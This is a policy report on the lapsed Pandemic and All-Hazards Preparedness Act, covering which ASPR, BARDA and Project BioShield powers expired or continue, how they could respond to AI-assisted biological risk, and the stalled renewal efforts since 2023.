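# The lapsed Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and ASPR's powers over AI-related biological risk

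## What PAHPA is and which powers over biological threats it gives ASPR

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) is the United States law that organises the work of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on pandemics, biological attacks and other health emergencies. Congress passed it in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. Most of that work falls to the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, who leads what is now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. Both the official and the office are called ASPR.

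Parts of PAHPA expired on 30 September 2023, and Congress has not passed a full renewal. The lapse interests people who worry about AI because ASPR looks like the natural agency to handle AI-related biological risk, meaning the chance that AI systems help someone make, obtain or use a harmful biological agent, by accident or on purpose. Whether the law gives ASPR that responsibility depends mostly on the wording of half a dozen sections of the Public Health Service Act, the older statute that PAHPA amends.

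### From September 11 to the 2019 renewal

On September 11, 2001, some federal medical teams were ready to work but had no clear direction about where to go. In a post marking the 25th anniversary of the attacks, ASPR (2026) traces PAHPA to that confusion, the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Before Katrina, Congress had already put the national stockpile of emergency medicines into law through a 2002 act. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 then strengthened the government's ability to develop and buy medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs, tests and devices that protect people against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats.

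The 2006 Act created the post of Assistant Secretary, moved the government's deployable medical teams under it, and set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop countermeasures. The Senate committee report on the bill (U.S. Senate, 2006) described a single chain of command, with the HHS Secretary leading the federal medical response and ASPR running the consolidated programmes. The 2013 renewal added planning duties, chiefly a five-year budget and a written strategy for countermeasures, and listed BARDA among the programmes under ASPR's authority. In 2019 Congress wrote into statute the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency body that HHS had founded in 2006 to set countermeasure priorities. The 2019 law also required ASPR to work with intelligence officials to keep a current assessment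 of national security threats, and to run initiatives against the serious ones.

Both renewals passed with little opposition. The House passed the 2013 bill 370 to 28, and both chambers passed the 2019 bill by voice vote, according to *Reauthorizing PAHPA* (Keyes and Zinberg, 2023), a brief from a think tank that wants a leaner federal health bureaucracy.

Congress passed a fourth law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in December 2022, after COVID-19. The Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023) describes it as separate from PAHPA's renewals and says it left most of PAHPA's expiry dates unchanged. The act did amend ASPR's duties, adding yearly exercises and yearly appearances before Congress, and it created a White House pandemic office whose director now co-chairs PHEMCE. Also in 2022, the HHS Secretary raised ASPR from a staff office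 to an agency equal in rank to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and gave it its present name. This change could not add to the powers Congress had granted ASPR, and the statute still uses the old title.

### What ASPR can do

The core text is section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act. As it stands in the U.S. Code, the Assistant Secretary is appointed by the President with the Senate's consent and works under the HHS Secretary's authority. ASPR has standing duties that don't depend on a triggering event. It advises the Secretary on health emergencies, deploys federal medical teams, oversees the advanced development and purchase of countermeasures, and coordinates with states and other departments. It also holds annual exercises, including some based on unknown threats for which no countermeasure exists.

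Subsection (f) of section 2811 seems the broadest. Under it, ASPR "shall implement strategic initiatives or activities to address threats" that pose a significant risk to public health and national security. The sentence ties these initiatives to the countermeasure duty, though the quoted words alone could cover AI-related biological risk. The activities that follow are of the same kind: speeding up the development, manufacture and stockpiling of countermeasures, making virus seeds and clinical trial lots, and maintaining or improving preparedness. The last of these is loosely worded and leaves the most room for a broader reading, but it still describes work for ASPR and puts no duty on anyone outside government.

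Section 2802 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Health Service Act* (2025), in a compilation current to November 2025, requires the HHS Secretary to send Congress a National Health Security Strategy and an implementation plan every four years, counting from 2018. The strategy describes potential health security threats and the process for preparing for them. One of its goals is to promote countermeasures against harmful agents, whether their release is natural, unintentional or deliberate. The Secretary could name AI as a threat in the strategy without new legislation, and the result would be a plan for federal agencies.

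Under section 2811-1, PHEMCE recommends which countermeasures the government should research, buy and stockpile. Its members include the heads of the CDC, the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs, and the Director of National Intelligence. If they disagree, the HHS Secretary decides. The section doesn't list the Department of Commerce or any office concerned with AI as a member, though the Secretary may add other agencies.

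BARDA funds the development of priority products. Under the U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* section, the Secretary acts through BARDA's director and may award contracts and grants or use "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the ordinary types of federal award. BARDA usually funds the expensive stage after basic and preclinical research, when products go through trials and commercial-scale manufacture. It may also fund earlier-stage candidates against "naturally occurring and man-made threats" that the Secretary judges a significant risk to national security. HHS alone makes that judgement, and BARDA need not wait for another department before it spends.

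Project BioShield lets HHS use a special reserve fund to buy products that have no significant commercial market. These purchases require a finding by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). HHS puts the products in the Strategic National Stockpile, which the Secretary maintains with ASPR and the CDC director. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary release the stockpile in an actual or potential public health emergency, at the Secretary's discretion.

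### What the law already has on emerging technology

The sections on the Assistant Secretary, the strategy and PHEMCE do not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence." The closest they come to a digital threat is cybersecurity. In 2019 Congress extended ASPR's coordinating role to cyber incidents that endanger national health security, which shows that it can add a technology by name when it chooses to.

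The U.S. Congress' *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act of 2019* (2019) also has a section on genomic engineering, whose heading calls for a review of the benefits of these technologies and their potential role in national security. That section did not change ASPR's list of duties in section 2811. The amendment notes to section 2811 list every section of the 2019 law that changed it, and the one on genomic engineering is not among them.

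The U.S. Code requires the National Biodefense Science Board, a permanent advisory body, to advise the HHS Secretary on "advances in biological and life sciences, biotechnology, and genetic engineering" as they bear on natural and man-made threats. AI models that design proteins or troubleshoot laboratory work fall well within that remit. The Board can hold hearings and take testimony, and it sends non-binding recommendations to the Secretary and Congress. Four of its 13 seats go to the drug, biotechnology and device industries, four to academia, and five to others such as a practising health professional and a public health official. No seat requires AI expertise, but the Secretary could appoint someone who has it, since ASPR (2026) was inviting applications for membership in October 2026.

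Section 2811 requires ASPR to coordinate with the Director of National Intelligence, DHS, the Defense Department and others to keep a current assessment of national security threats. ASPR also serves with the intelligence director on PHEMCE. If an intelligence agency learned that a terrorist group was using a chatbot to plan work with a pathogen, it would have a lawful and expected way to tell ASPR. But Section 2811 does not give ASPR a right to demand information.

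The law gives more support to the use of AI as a tool. BARDA may fund "research tools" that help to discover, develop or make countermeasures, and the definition expressly includes computer systems and software. BARDA therefore needs no new authority to award a grant for AI-assisted vaccine design.

### A worked example

Suppose government testers find that an AI model gives useful help with a dangerous virus that has no approved treatment. The model's developer did not intend this, and nobody has fallen ill yet.

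ASPR learns of the finding through its threat-assessment work, but DHS takes the first formal step. The Secretary of Homeland Security must continually assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and determine which of them present a "material threat" to the population, sufficient to affect national security. DHS must use all the relevant information to which it is entitled, whatever its classification. The AI finding therefore counts as evidence, since a virus that more people can make is a more serious threat. But the determination applies to agents, so DHS can use this procedure to list the virus but not the AI model. If the virus is already listed, DHS may have nothing left to determine.

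The HHS Secretary then assesses how exposure to the virus would affect public health and decides whether countermeasures are necessary, and the two departments notify Congress. HHS next checks which countermeasures already exist. If none is suitable, the two secretaries may jointly propose to the President a public call for one. The call would include a commitment to buy the first product that qualifies, provided Congress has supplied the money. The proposal should state the number of doses, the minimum safety and effectiveness, and an estimated price. If the President approves, the secretaries announce the call to companies that might respond.

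Meanwhile, PHEMCE weighs the virus against the other threats on its list. DHS and intelligence partners provide information on deliberate threats, other experts consider how new pathogens might emerge naturally, and the dangers that pose the greatest risk to national security become "priority threats" (ASPR, 2026). PHEMCE estimates that a well-developed portfolio would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and projects a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at its 2026 level. With limited funding, adding a threat to the list may lower the priority of another.

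If the virus ranks high enough, BARDA can issue contracts for advanced development. BARDA's initiatives may also address threats that could become resistant to existing countermeasures, which could include a known pathogen that someone altered with an AI model's help. For a project that HHS expects to spend more than $100 million on, BARDA may normally use an "other transaction" only after the department's Assistant Secretary for Financial Resources finds in writing that the flexibility is essential to the project's success.

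BioShield then lets HHS buy products that have FDA approval or emergency authorisation, or whose data support a reasonable conclusion that they will qualify for approval within ten years. HHS normally pays on delivery. It may advance up to 10 per cent of the price if the project needs it, and a further 5 per cent for each milestone, to a ceiling of half the contract. The doses go into the stockpile, where an annual review checks the contents against current threats. The Secretary can send them out in an actual or threatened emergency.

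This process has two weaknesses for this kind of risk. First, ASPR says the work takes years, while developers now release new models every few months. Second, the process works best for known agents. If the model helped someone design a new one, DHS would have to determine that an agent that may not yet exist is a material threat. The wording on "emerging threats" leaves some room for that, and BARDA could fund broad-spectrum drugs or adaptable vaccine platforms without any DHS finding, but the purchase guarantee is harder to use when nobody can specify the product. Even if the process produces a better treatment for the virus, the AI model will still provide the same help as before unless its developer or another part of government has acted.

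### Where ASPR's power stops

ASPR cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing, and it has no subpoena, inspection power or penalty to use if the developer declines. Its staff could query a public model, as anyone can. A developer could also invite ASPR to run deeper tests, since section 2811 encourages partnerships with private bodies that have useful capabilities. A catch-all clause allows the Secretary to assign ASPR "other duties", but this only lets the Secretary move work around inside HHS. It does not give ASPR power over general-purpose AI models, because Congress never gave the department that power.

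Orders to a developer, such as a demand to add safeguards or withdraw a model, would fail for the same reason. The BioShield provisions let the Secretary write regulations, but only to carry out those provisions, which concern procurement, so a rule about chatbots would not survive a legal challenge.

ASPR has a little more influence through its funding. BARDA could, for example, require an award recipient to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen their orders. The requirement would bind only that recipient, and only for that award. It would not apply to customers who take no federal money.

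HHS has twice published guidance through ASPR on gene synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA or RNA run on their customers and orders. People often assume from this that ASPR regulates screening. The 2010 guidance asked sellers of double-stranded DNA to verify their customers and to compare orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. The 2023 version extended the advice to RNA and single-stranded DNA, to makers of benchtop synthesis machines and to the people who buy and use the products. It also widened the definition of a sequence of concern to cover genetic sequences that may contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin, even if they come from organisms that aren't on official lists.

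Both documents are voluntary. None of the PAHPA provisions described above directs ASPR to set screening standards or requires sellers to follow them. The closest legal basis is the general role Congress gave HHS and ASPR in leading, advising on and coordinating preparedness. That is enough for publishing recommendations, since an agency needs no special permission to give advice. But ASPR cannot compel DNA sellers to screen, because it would need authority from Congress to punish a company for ignoring its advice. Proposals to create a duty to screen came later, in separate bills and drafts.

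Other agencies administer the related binding rules. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly run the federal select agent programme, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat. The programme's legal authority is older than PAHPA and separate from it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)* (2007), written three months after PAHPA became law, lists the programme among the other expiring authorities that Congress still had to address. The rules cover synthetic DNA that can by itself produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A company that made and shipped such material without registration would be breaking the law and would answer to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Under the guidance, sellers still choose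 whether to screen orders for shorter fragments, which make up most orders.

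## What expired in September 2023 and what stayed in force

The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) describes the provisions that expired on 30 September 2023 as mostly authorizations of appropriations. These provide guidance in law on how much Congress may spend on a programme in given years, while separate appropriations laws provide the money. ASPR's duties have no end date and remained in force. A few other powers do have end dates, and Congress has kept nearly all of them in force with short extensions.

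"PAHPA expired" can therefore refer to quite different things, and the legal effect depends on which one the speaker means.

### What a lapse does

The sections that set out ASPR's job, the National Health Security Strategy and PHEMCE continue until Congress repeals or amends them. Without a renewal, they go without the updates it would bring. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) lists health powers with end dates in 2025, 2026 or 2027. ASPR's general duties are not among them, though the list is not guaranteed to be complete.

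The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) distinguishes authorizations of appropriations from enabling laws, which create a programme and set its rules. When an authorization of appropriations expires, the enabling law remains in force, and HHS can keep running the programme as long as Congress funds it. House rules allow members to object to spending that has no current authorization, but the House routinely waives those rules.

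A sunset clause ends a power on a set date, after which HHS can't use it even if it has the staff and money. Section 319(a) of the Public Health Service Act lets the HHS Secretary declare a public health emergency. Each declaration lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, but the power to make one has no end date. Section 319(e), which lets the Secretary approve the temporary reassignment of state, tribal and local health staff during an emergency, has a sunset clause.

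The table below shows which main provisions expired and which stayed in force. Its entries for BARDA and stockpile spending draw on the Senate HELP Committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, a summary of a 2023 renewal bill that would have reauthorized both through fiscal year 2028. Federal fiscal years end on 30 September, so an authorization for fiscal year 2023 expired on 30 September 2023, the date usually given for PAHPA's expiry.

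| Kind of provision | Provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | ASPR's leadership, coordination and threat-assessment duties (section 2811) | In force |
| No end date | National Health Security Strategy (section 2802) | In force |
| No end date | PHEMCE (section 2811-1) | In force |
| No end date | BARDA's general power to award contracts and grants (section 319L) | In force |
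| No end date | Declaration of a public health emergency (section 319(a)) | In force |
| Authorization of appropriations | State preparedness grants, run by the CDC (section 319C-1) | Expired; the programme continues |
| Authorization of appropriations | Hospital Preparedness Program, run by ASPR (section 319C-2) | Expired; the programme continues |
| Authorization of appropriations | Spending on BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile | Expired; both continue |
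| Sunset clause | Temporary reassignment of state, tribal and local staff (section 319(e)) | In force until 31 December 2026 |
| Sunset clause | Protection of sensitive BARDA information from disclosure (section 319L(e)(1)(D)) | In force until 31 December 2026 |
| Sunset clause | Limited antitrust exemption for countermeasure makers (section 319L-1(b)) | In force until 31 December 2026 |
| Sunset clause | Direct hiring for the National Disaster Medical System (section 2812(c)(4)(B)) | In force until 31 December 2026 |
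| Sunset clause | Advisory committees on children, seniors and people with disabilities in disasters (sections 2811A to 2811C) | In force until 31 December 2026 |
| Sunset clause | Priority review voucher for countermeasures (section 565A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act) | No new awards since 1 October 2023 |

BARDA also partners with a nonprofit that uses venture-capital methods to speed up countermeasures. The authority for this partnership runs to 30 September 2028, according to a letter from the Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026), which wants Congress to remove the end date.

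### Eight extensions

Congress extended the expiring powers mostly through continuing resolutions, the stopgap laws that fund the government when lawmakers have not agreed on a full budget. The U.S. Code notes in Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies* give the full sequence of extensions for the staff-reassignment power.

| Date of the law | New end date |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
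| 17 November 2023 | 19 January 2024 |
| 19 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 |
| 9 March 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
| 21 December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| 15 March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | 31 December 2026 |

This power did not lapse in September 2023 because Congress extended it on the day it was due to end. Congress eventually began extending the other sunset powers, except the voucher, along with it. Axios (2024) reported that the January 2024 stopgap covered disaster-team hiring, staff reassignment, the three committees and certain BARDA partnership powers. The March 2025 law gave seven provisions (counting each committee separately) the same end date, 30 September 2025.

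Congress missed that date. The government shut down on 1 October 2025, and all seven provisions lapsed for about six weeks, until 12 November. The extension text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) replaces the old date with 30 January 2026. The section on farm programmes in the same document makes its changes apply as if Congress had enacted them on 30 September. The section on the PAHPA powers has no such wording, so it didn't clearly cover the lapse.

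The powers lapsed again, more briefly, from 30 January 2026 until Congress restored them on 3 February. Both gaps coincided with wider lapses in HHS funding, which the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* describes as separate. This makes it hard to distinguish the effect of losing a PAHPA power from the effect of a shutdown.

The next deadline for the PAHPA powers is 31 December 2026, after the government's current stopgap funding ends on 11 December. The House cleared that stopgap on 1 September (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Its division on general extensions does not mention the PAHPA powers, which already had a later deadline (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). If Congress passes another stopgap without extending these powers, HHS could stay open in January after they have lapsed.

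On 3 December, Senate leaders were trying to combine a stopgap with the annual defence bill and other year-end measures. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that negotiations were continuing and the text might appear that weekend.

### The voucher that did lapse

The countermeasure voucher is the clearest loss. A company that won approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed threat could receive a voucher for faster FDA review of another product. It could use or sell the voucher, which gave it a reason to work on products with few ordinary customers.

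The FDA says it has had no authority to award these vouchers since 1 October 2023, though companies can still use the ones they already hold. Congress created the programme in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, so it isn't strictly part of PAHPA. Accounts of the lapse often include it because it ended at almost the same time and the Senate's renewal bill would have revived it.

The countermeasure voucher has been unavailable for more than three years, and no stopgap has restored it. In February 2026 Congress renewed a similar voucher for rare childhood diseases through fiscal year 2029, but the section-by-section summary in House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Health Care Extenders* lists nothing for countermeasures. Before the lapse, the head of an industry coalition told Axios (2023) that the countermeasure voucher was "a catalyst for innovation and preparedness." The coalition's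 members stood to gain from the voucher, and the statement doesn't show how many products companies would drop without it.

HHS has lost one other relevant power, which until 29 December 2025 let it award new contracts to expand domestic manufacture of certain critical antibiotics. It came from the PREVENT Pandemics Act, so it also falls outside PAHPA.

### What happened to the money

The Hospital Preparedness Program continued after its authorization ended with fiscal year 2023. ASPR runs it through agreements with health departments, which use the money to prepare hospitals for emergencies. Congress funded the programme in fiscal year 2024. For 2025, Congress kept most HHS funding at the 2024 level, although the Congressional Research Service could not establish the exact amounts for some PAHPA programmes. The programme received $240 million for 2026, according to a letter to Congress from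 the American Hospital Association (2026).

According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, the stopgap for fiscal year 2027 continues 2026 funding levels with some changes. If the rate stays at $240 million a year, the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December would provide about $47 million, which the expired authorization does not reduce.

The programme's funding peaked at $520 million in fiscal year 2003, and the 2026 figure is 54 per cent lower even before adjusting for inflation. The hospital association describes a decline since the programme's early years in both authorized amounts and appropriations, and does not attribute it to the 2023 lapse. Congress cut the programme's funding while its authorization was current, and a new authorization would not oblige Congress to reverse those cuts.

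Core public health funding for the CDC, which runs the separate preparedness grants to states, has also stayed roughly flat since fiscal year 2023, with slight decreases in 2024 and 2026, according to Sekar and DeBoth's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). The total did not fall sharply when PAHPA's authorizations ended, but it covers far more than preparedness, so it could hide a cut to a single grant.

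### Claims of harm

Supporters of renewal mainly say the lapse creates uncertainty. In November 2026 Representatives Neal Dunn and Lori Trahan introduced a new renewal bill, the Dunn–Trahan bill. The announcement, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), says the 2023 expiry created uncertainty for health agencies, private partners and countermeasure supply chains. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the same point at a panel discussion, according to *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy, writing for the association of state health officials, says Congress has "cobbled together" authorization for many programmes through stopgaps.

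This could do damage. A company may need years to take a vaccine through trials, and the government may be its only large customer. If Congress sets out five years of intended spending, the company has some reason to expect that BARDA will still want the vaccine when the trials end. A health department deciding whether to hire permanent staff faces a similar problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)* argues on these grounds that the country should not rely on "last-minute, short-term extensions."

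Murphy's article, the Johns Hopkins brief and the hospital association's letter offer little evidence that the lapse caused harm. They name no contract that BARDA delayed, worker who left or grant that shrank because of it, and they identify no emergency in which HHS needed one of the sunset powers during a gap. The lapse may still have caused harm, since a company that quietly decided against a biodefence project would leave little public trace, and advocates writing short documents need not list every case.

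The uncertainty also has other causes. In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed eliminating some ASPR programmes and moving others to different parts of HHS. The two shutdowns would have interrupted funding even if PAHPA had been renewed. Several speakers at the panel Murphy describes wanted steady funding, which an authorization can encourage but only an appropriations law can provide. A renewal would settle the end dates and give the appropriations committees new figures to work from, but companies and health departments would still have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money.

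### The powers that bear on AI

If the government testers in the earlier example had made their finding about an AI model and a dangerous virus on 15 October 2025, during the longer gap, the shutdown might have slowed the response. The law would still have allowed every step from the DHS determination to a BioShield purchase, provided the agencies had money available. ASPR could also have revised its guidance on gene synthesis screening.

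BARDA would, however, have lacked its special exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which covers certain material whose disclosure could compromise national security. The exemption matters for AI-related biological risk because it would be dangerous to publish a record of which changes let a virus escape an existing vaccine. Other exemptions, such as the one for classified documents, would have covered some of this material. HHS also could not have offered companies new antitrust protection for joint talks about a countermeasure.

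Both powers are back in force until 31 December 2026, but a company that developed a treatment for the virus today still could not earn a countermeasure voucher. The lapse did not take away any power over AI developers or DNA sellers, because PAHPA had never given ASPR any.

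## The attempts to renew the law and the dispute over ASPR's mandate

Three renewal bills cleared their committees in July 2023, more than two months before the September deadline, but none became law. The main argument in the House was about drug shortages, and whether a preparedness law was the right place to give the FDA more power over drug makers. It had little to do with ASPR. People disagreed about how large and how independent ASPR should be, but mostly in testimony and think-tank papers, and there is little sign that this disagreement decided any votes.

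### Three bills in July 2023

House Republicans split their renewal into two bills, H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421, both led by Representative Richard Hudson. They wanted a "clean" renewal that would extend existing programmes with few changes. Democrats wanted to use the bills to address drug shortages, which then affected more than 200 medicines, from cancer drugs to antibiotics, according to the industry news site PharmaVoice.

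At a hearing in June, Representative Anna Eshoo, a co-sponsor of the 2006 Act, argued that "it's in the DNA of PAHPA to address gaps in supply" (Axios, 2023). Hudson thought the House could pass a separate package on shortages later. Section 2811 of the existing statute gave Eshoo's argument some support, since it already requires ASPR to plan for medical supply needs. But a shortage of a routine cancer drug in an ordinary year is not obviously a public health emergency, and the new powers Democrats wanted would have gone to the FDA. Keyes and Zinberg, writing for the Paragon Health Institute that July, added that the causes of the shortages predated the pandemic.

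Neither side gave way. When the health subcommittee took up the bills on 13 July, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of letting their far right dictate policy, according to Axios (2023). Democrats published their own renewal bill the night before the full committee met, and the committee rejected it when it was offered as an amendment. Pallone (2023), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, called this the first partisan vote on the law in full committee. Republicans blamed the Democrats. Hudson begged them to "come back to the table", Axios (2023) reported, and the committee's chair offered to work with them on a separate draft on shortages.

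The House and Senate also disagreed over funding. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 17* (2023) records a 26–22 vote to keep CDC programmes in H.R. 4420 at their existing authorization levels. The U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) (S. 2333) would have raised the ceiling for the CDC's preparedness grants to states from $685 million to $735 million a year.

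Staff for four senators from both sides worked out the Senate bill in weekly meetings, and the senators gave up their most contentious ideas. Bernie Sanders, who chaired the health committee, wanted companies to sell medicines developed with taxpayer money at the lowest price charged in any G7 country. Bill Cassidy, the committee's senior Republican, wanted an extra FDA review voucher for makers of countermeasures. According to PharmaVoice, Sanders settled for a $3 million study of drug funding and Cassidy for a plain renewal of the existing voucher. To address shortages, the bill still would have required manufacturers to warn HHS six months before an expected interruption.

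The drug industry had lobbied on both points. *PAHPA legislation moves forward in Senate and House*, a Bio.News article from the biotechnology industry's trade association, welcomed the removal of the pricing clause and the absence of shortage measures from the House bills.

The table gives the committee votes. The House figures come from the bill trackers Congress Docket and Legilist, and the Senate figure comes from *House and Senate Committees Approve PAHPA Reauthorization Bills*, a notice by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

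| Date | Committee | Bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2023 | House health subcommittee | H.R. 4420 | 16–12 |
| 13 July 2023 | House health subcommittee | H.R. 4421 | 17–11 |
| 19 July 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | H.R. 4420 | 27–22 |
| 19 July 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | H.R. 4421 | 28–23 |
| 20 July 2023 | Senate health committee | S. 2333 | 17–3, with one "present" |

Three Republicans, Rand Paul, Mike Braun and Tommy Tuberville, voted against the Senate bill. Much of the debate was about Paul's amendment, which the committee rejected. It would have banned federal funding in China for gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

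Before these votes, a former senator and a former CDC director argued in an op-ed that only a "lean" bill could pass. The committee results suggest otherwise. The leaner House bills passed on party lines, while the Senate bill, which included additional programmes and a shortage measure, won the votes of six of the committee's ten Republicans. But these were only committee votes, and the full House might well have rejected the Senate's text.

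Sanders reported S. 2333 to the Senate on 6 September, 24 days before the deadline. Reiling (2026), an advocate at the Global Health Technologies Coalition, attributes the stall that followed to the differences in the House.

### December 2024 and the year after

The next real chance came in December 2024, when negotiators included a PAHPA renewal in a bipartisan health package attached to the year-end stopgap spending bill. Congress removed the renewal, along with many other provisions, after members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the bill's size and scope. Murphy, who gives this account, mentions no objection to PAHPA itself.

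Murphy also blames the size of the PAHPA bill, which covers many programmes and competes for attention with government funding. A year-end package helps because leaders can pass dozens of measures in one vote, but a renewal included in one can fail because of an unrelated dispute.

Neither Murphy nor Reiling mentions a renewal vote in 2025. Both go straight from the failed package to a new House effort in 2026.

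### The case for a stronger ASPR

Dawn O'Connell, who led ASPR under President Biden, asked for new powers at a hearing in May 2023. Her testimony appears in the Senate HELP Committee's *Preparing for the Next Public Health Emergency* (2024). O'Connell told senators that early in the pandemic, HHS could not buy supplies as fast as the country needed them, so the Defense Department used its own contracting powers to handle more than $90 billion of contracts for ASPR over three years. The two departments' agreement was due to end with fiscal year 2023, on the same day as PAHPA's authorizations.

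O'Connell wanted ASPR to be able to do this work itself, so that it could fund a prototype and carry a successful one into advanced research without holding a second competition. O'Connell also asked for permanent authority to build factories for protective equipment and medical supplies, and for faster hiring and more flexible pay, since ASPR had borrowed staff from the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

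PHEMCE currently makes recommendations on countermeasures. Section 201 of S. 2333 would have had ASPR lead "the development and approval" of countermeasure requirements, which in practice specify what a product must do and how much of it the country needs. These requirements would have informed HHS's decisions on research, purchasing and restocking. ASPR would also have written a countermeasure strategy every two years, after consulting PHEMCE, and its multiyear budget plan would have included a professional judgement of what the work needed.

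The same section would have raised the authorization in section 2811(f), the broadly worded subsection on strategic initiatives, from $250 million to $335 million a year. The bill would also have added emerging infectious diseases to that subsection by name.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, went further in *Preparing for Pandemic Preparedness Legislation* (2023), a letter to the Senate health committee. The letter proposed contracting powers modelled on the Defense Department's, and powers to expand industrial capacity like those in the Defense Production Act. It also called for more ASPR and PHEMCE staff with security clearances, which would let more people at ASPR read what the intelligence agencies chose to share.

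In its letter, IFP's most important proposal for AI was to rewrite Project BioShield's clause on material threats, which fits newly designed viruses poorly. The change would let BioShield money also pay for capabilities that work against several threats, such as vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt quickly. IFP also proposed that ASPR oversee DNA sellers and their customers.

According to Keyes and Zinberg, both the House and Senate bills would have required BARDA to identify and develop countermeasures for viruses with pandemic potential, though the Senate's version was more prescriptive.

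### The case for limits

Keyes and Zinberg, writing for Paragon, reject the view that federal health agencies failed during COVID-19 because they had too few resources. They call the problems "failures of execution". They also think the government can't prepare for every hypothetical threat and should instead rely on partnerships with companies that can adapt when one appears.

Keyes and Zinberg also argue that the White House pandemic office largely duplicates ASPR's work. The same law that created the office authorized ARPA-H, a new agency for ambitious health research, which they say overlaps significantly with BARDA. They expect that having so many bodies in charge will cause confusion about who gives the orders in an emergency. The law prohibits redundancy between ASPR and the White House office, but they dismiss that line as a "throwaway".

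Paragon credits BARDA with a significant role in developing the COVID-19 vaccines and does not argue for a weak ASPR. It notes that the House bills would have clarified ASPR's role by requiring it to coordinate the administration of the stockpile and write a plan for diagnostic testing. IFP also saw a problem with overlap, in its case between ASPR and FEMA, and wanted joint exercises and a joint hearing or briefing every five years. IFP would reaffirm ASPR as the lead and give it more tools, while Paragon would first remove the duplicate functions.

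S. 2333 would have added the director of the White House office to two of ASPR's coordination duties, alongside the national security adviser. The bill would have brought both offices into the same discussions without deciding which one leads.

It is harder to tell whether ASPR lacked powers in 2020 or used the ones it had badly. The $90 billion in contracts is good evidence that HHS could not do the buying alone, although O'Connell was asking for a bigger agency and had an interest in saying so. The contracts also show that the Defense Department was a workable substitute, so it is fair to ask why ASPR should build a copy of a purchasing system that already exists. The best reason is that the Defense Department might be too busy to help, for example if a biological attack came during a war.

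Paragon's explanation fits the stockpile better. At the May hearing, Cassidy recalled that the government had dumped nearly expired masks just as the pandemic began. He blamed poor management, and new contracting powers would not have prevented the dumping.

The "guardrails" that Keyes and Zinberg propose concern emergency powers, most of which belong to the HHS Secretary. They suggest more congressional review of emergency declarations, and conditions to stop federal grants from promoting mandates and lockdowns. On the day the House committee approved the renewal bills, it also approved, on party lines, a separate bill requiring Congress to vote every six months on whether to continue an emergency. Such a vote would check a Secretary who prolonged an emergency too long, but it could also end one too early. Neither outcome would affect BARDA much, since it can fund countermeasures without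 a declared emergency.

### Changes without a new law

While Congress argued, successive administrations changed ASPR on their own. For example, one administration promoted the agency in 2022, and O'Connell then reorganised it so that the Strategic National Stockpile reported directly to the head of ASPR.

In March 2025, under the second Trump administration, HHS announced that it would transfer ASPR to the CDC as part of a wider restructuring. This would have ended the independence that O'Connell had valued. It also fit poorly with Paragon's advice, because Keyes and Zinberg wanted the CDC to return to its core work on infectious disease, while ASPR's work includes hurricanes and radiological threats.

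ASPR nevertheless appears to have remained a separate agency. In February 2026, Murphy described a panel at which ASPR's principal deputy, John Knox, presented the agency's own strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2029. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), which ASPR posted in September, still treats the stockpile and the disaster medical teams as the agency's responsibility. Even if HHS had moved the staff, section 2811 would still have assigned the duties to a Senate-confirmed Assistant Secretary.

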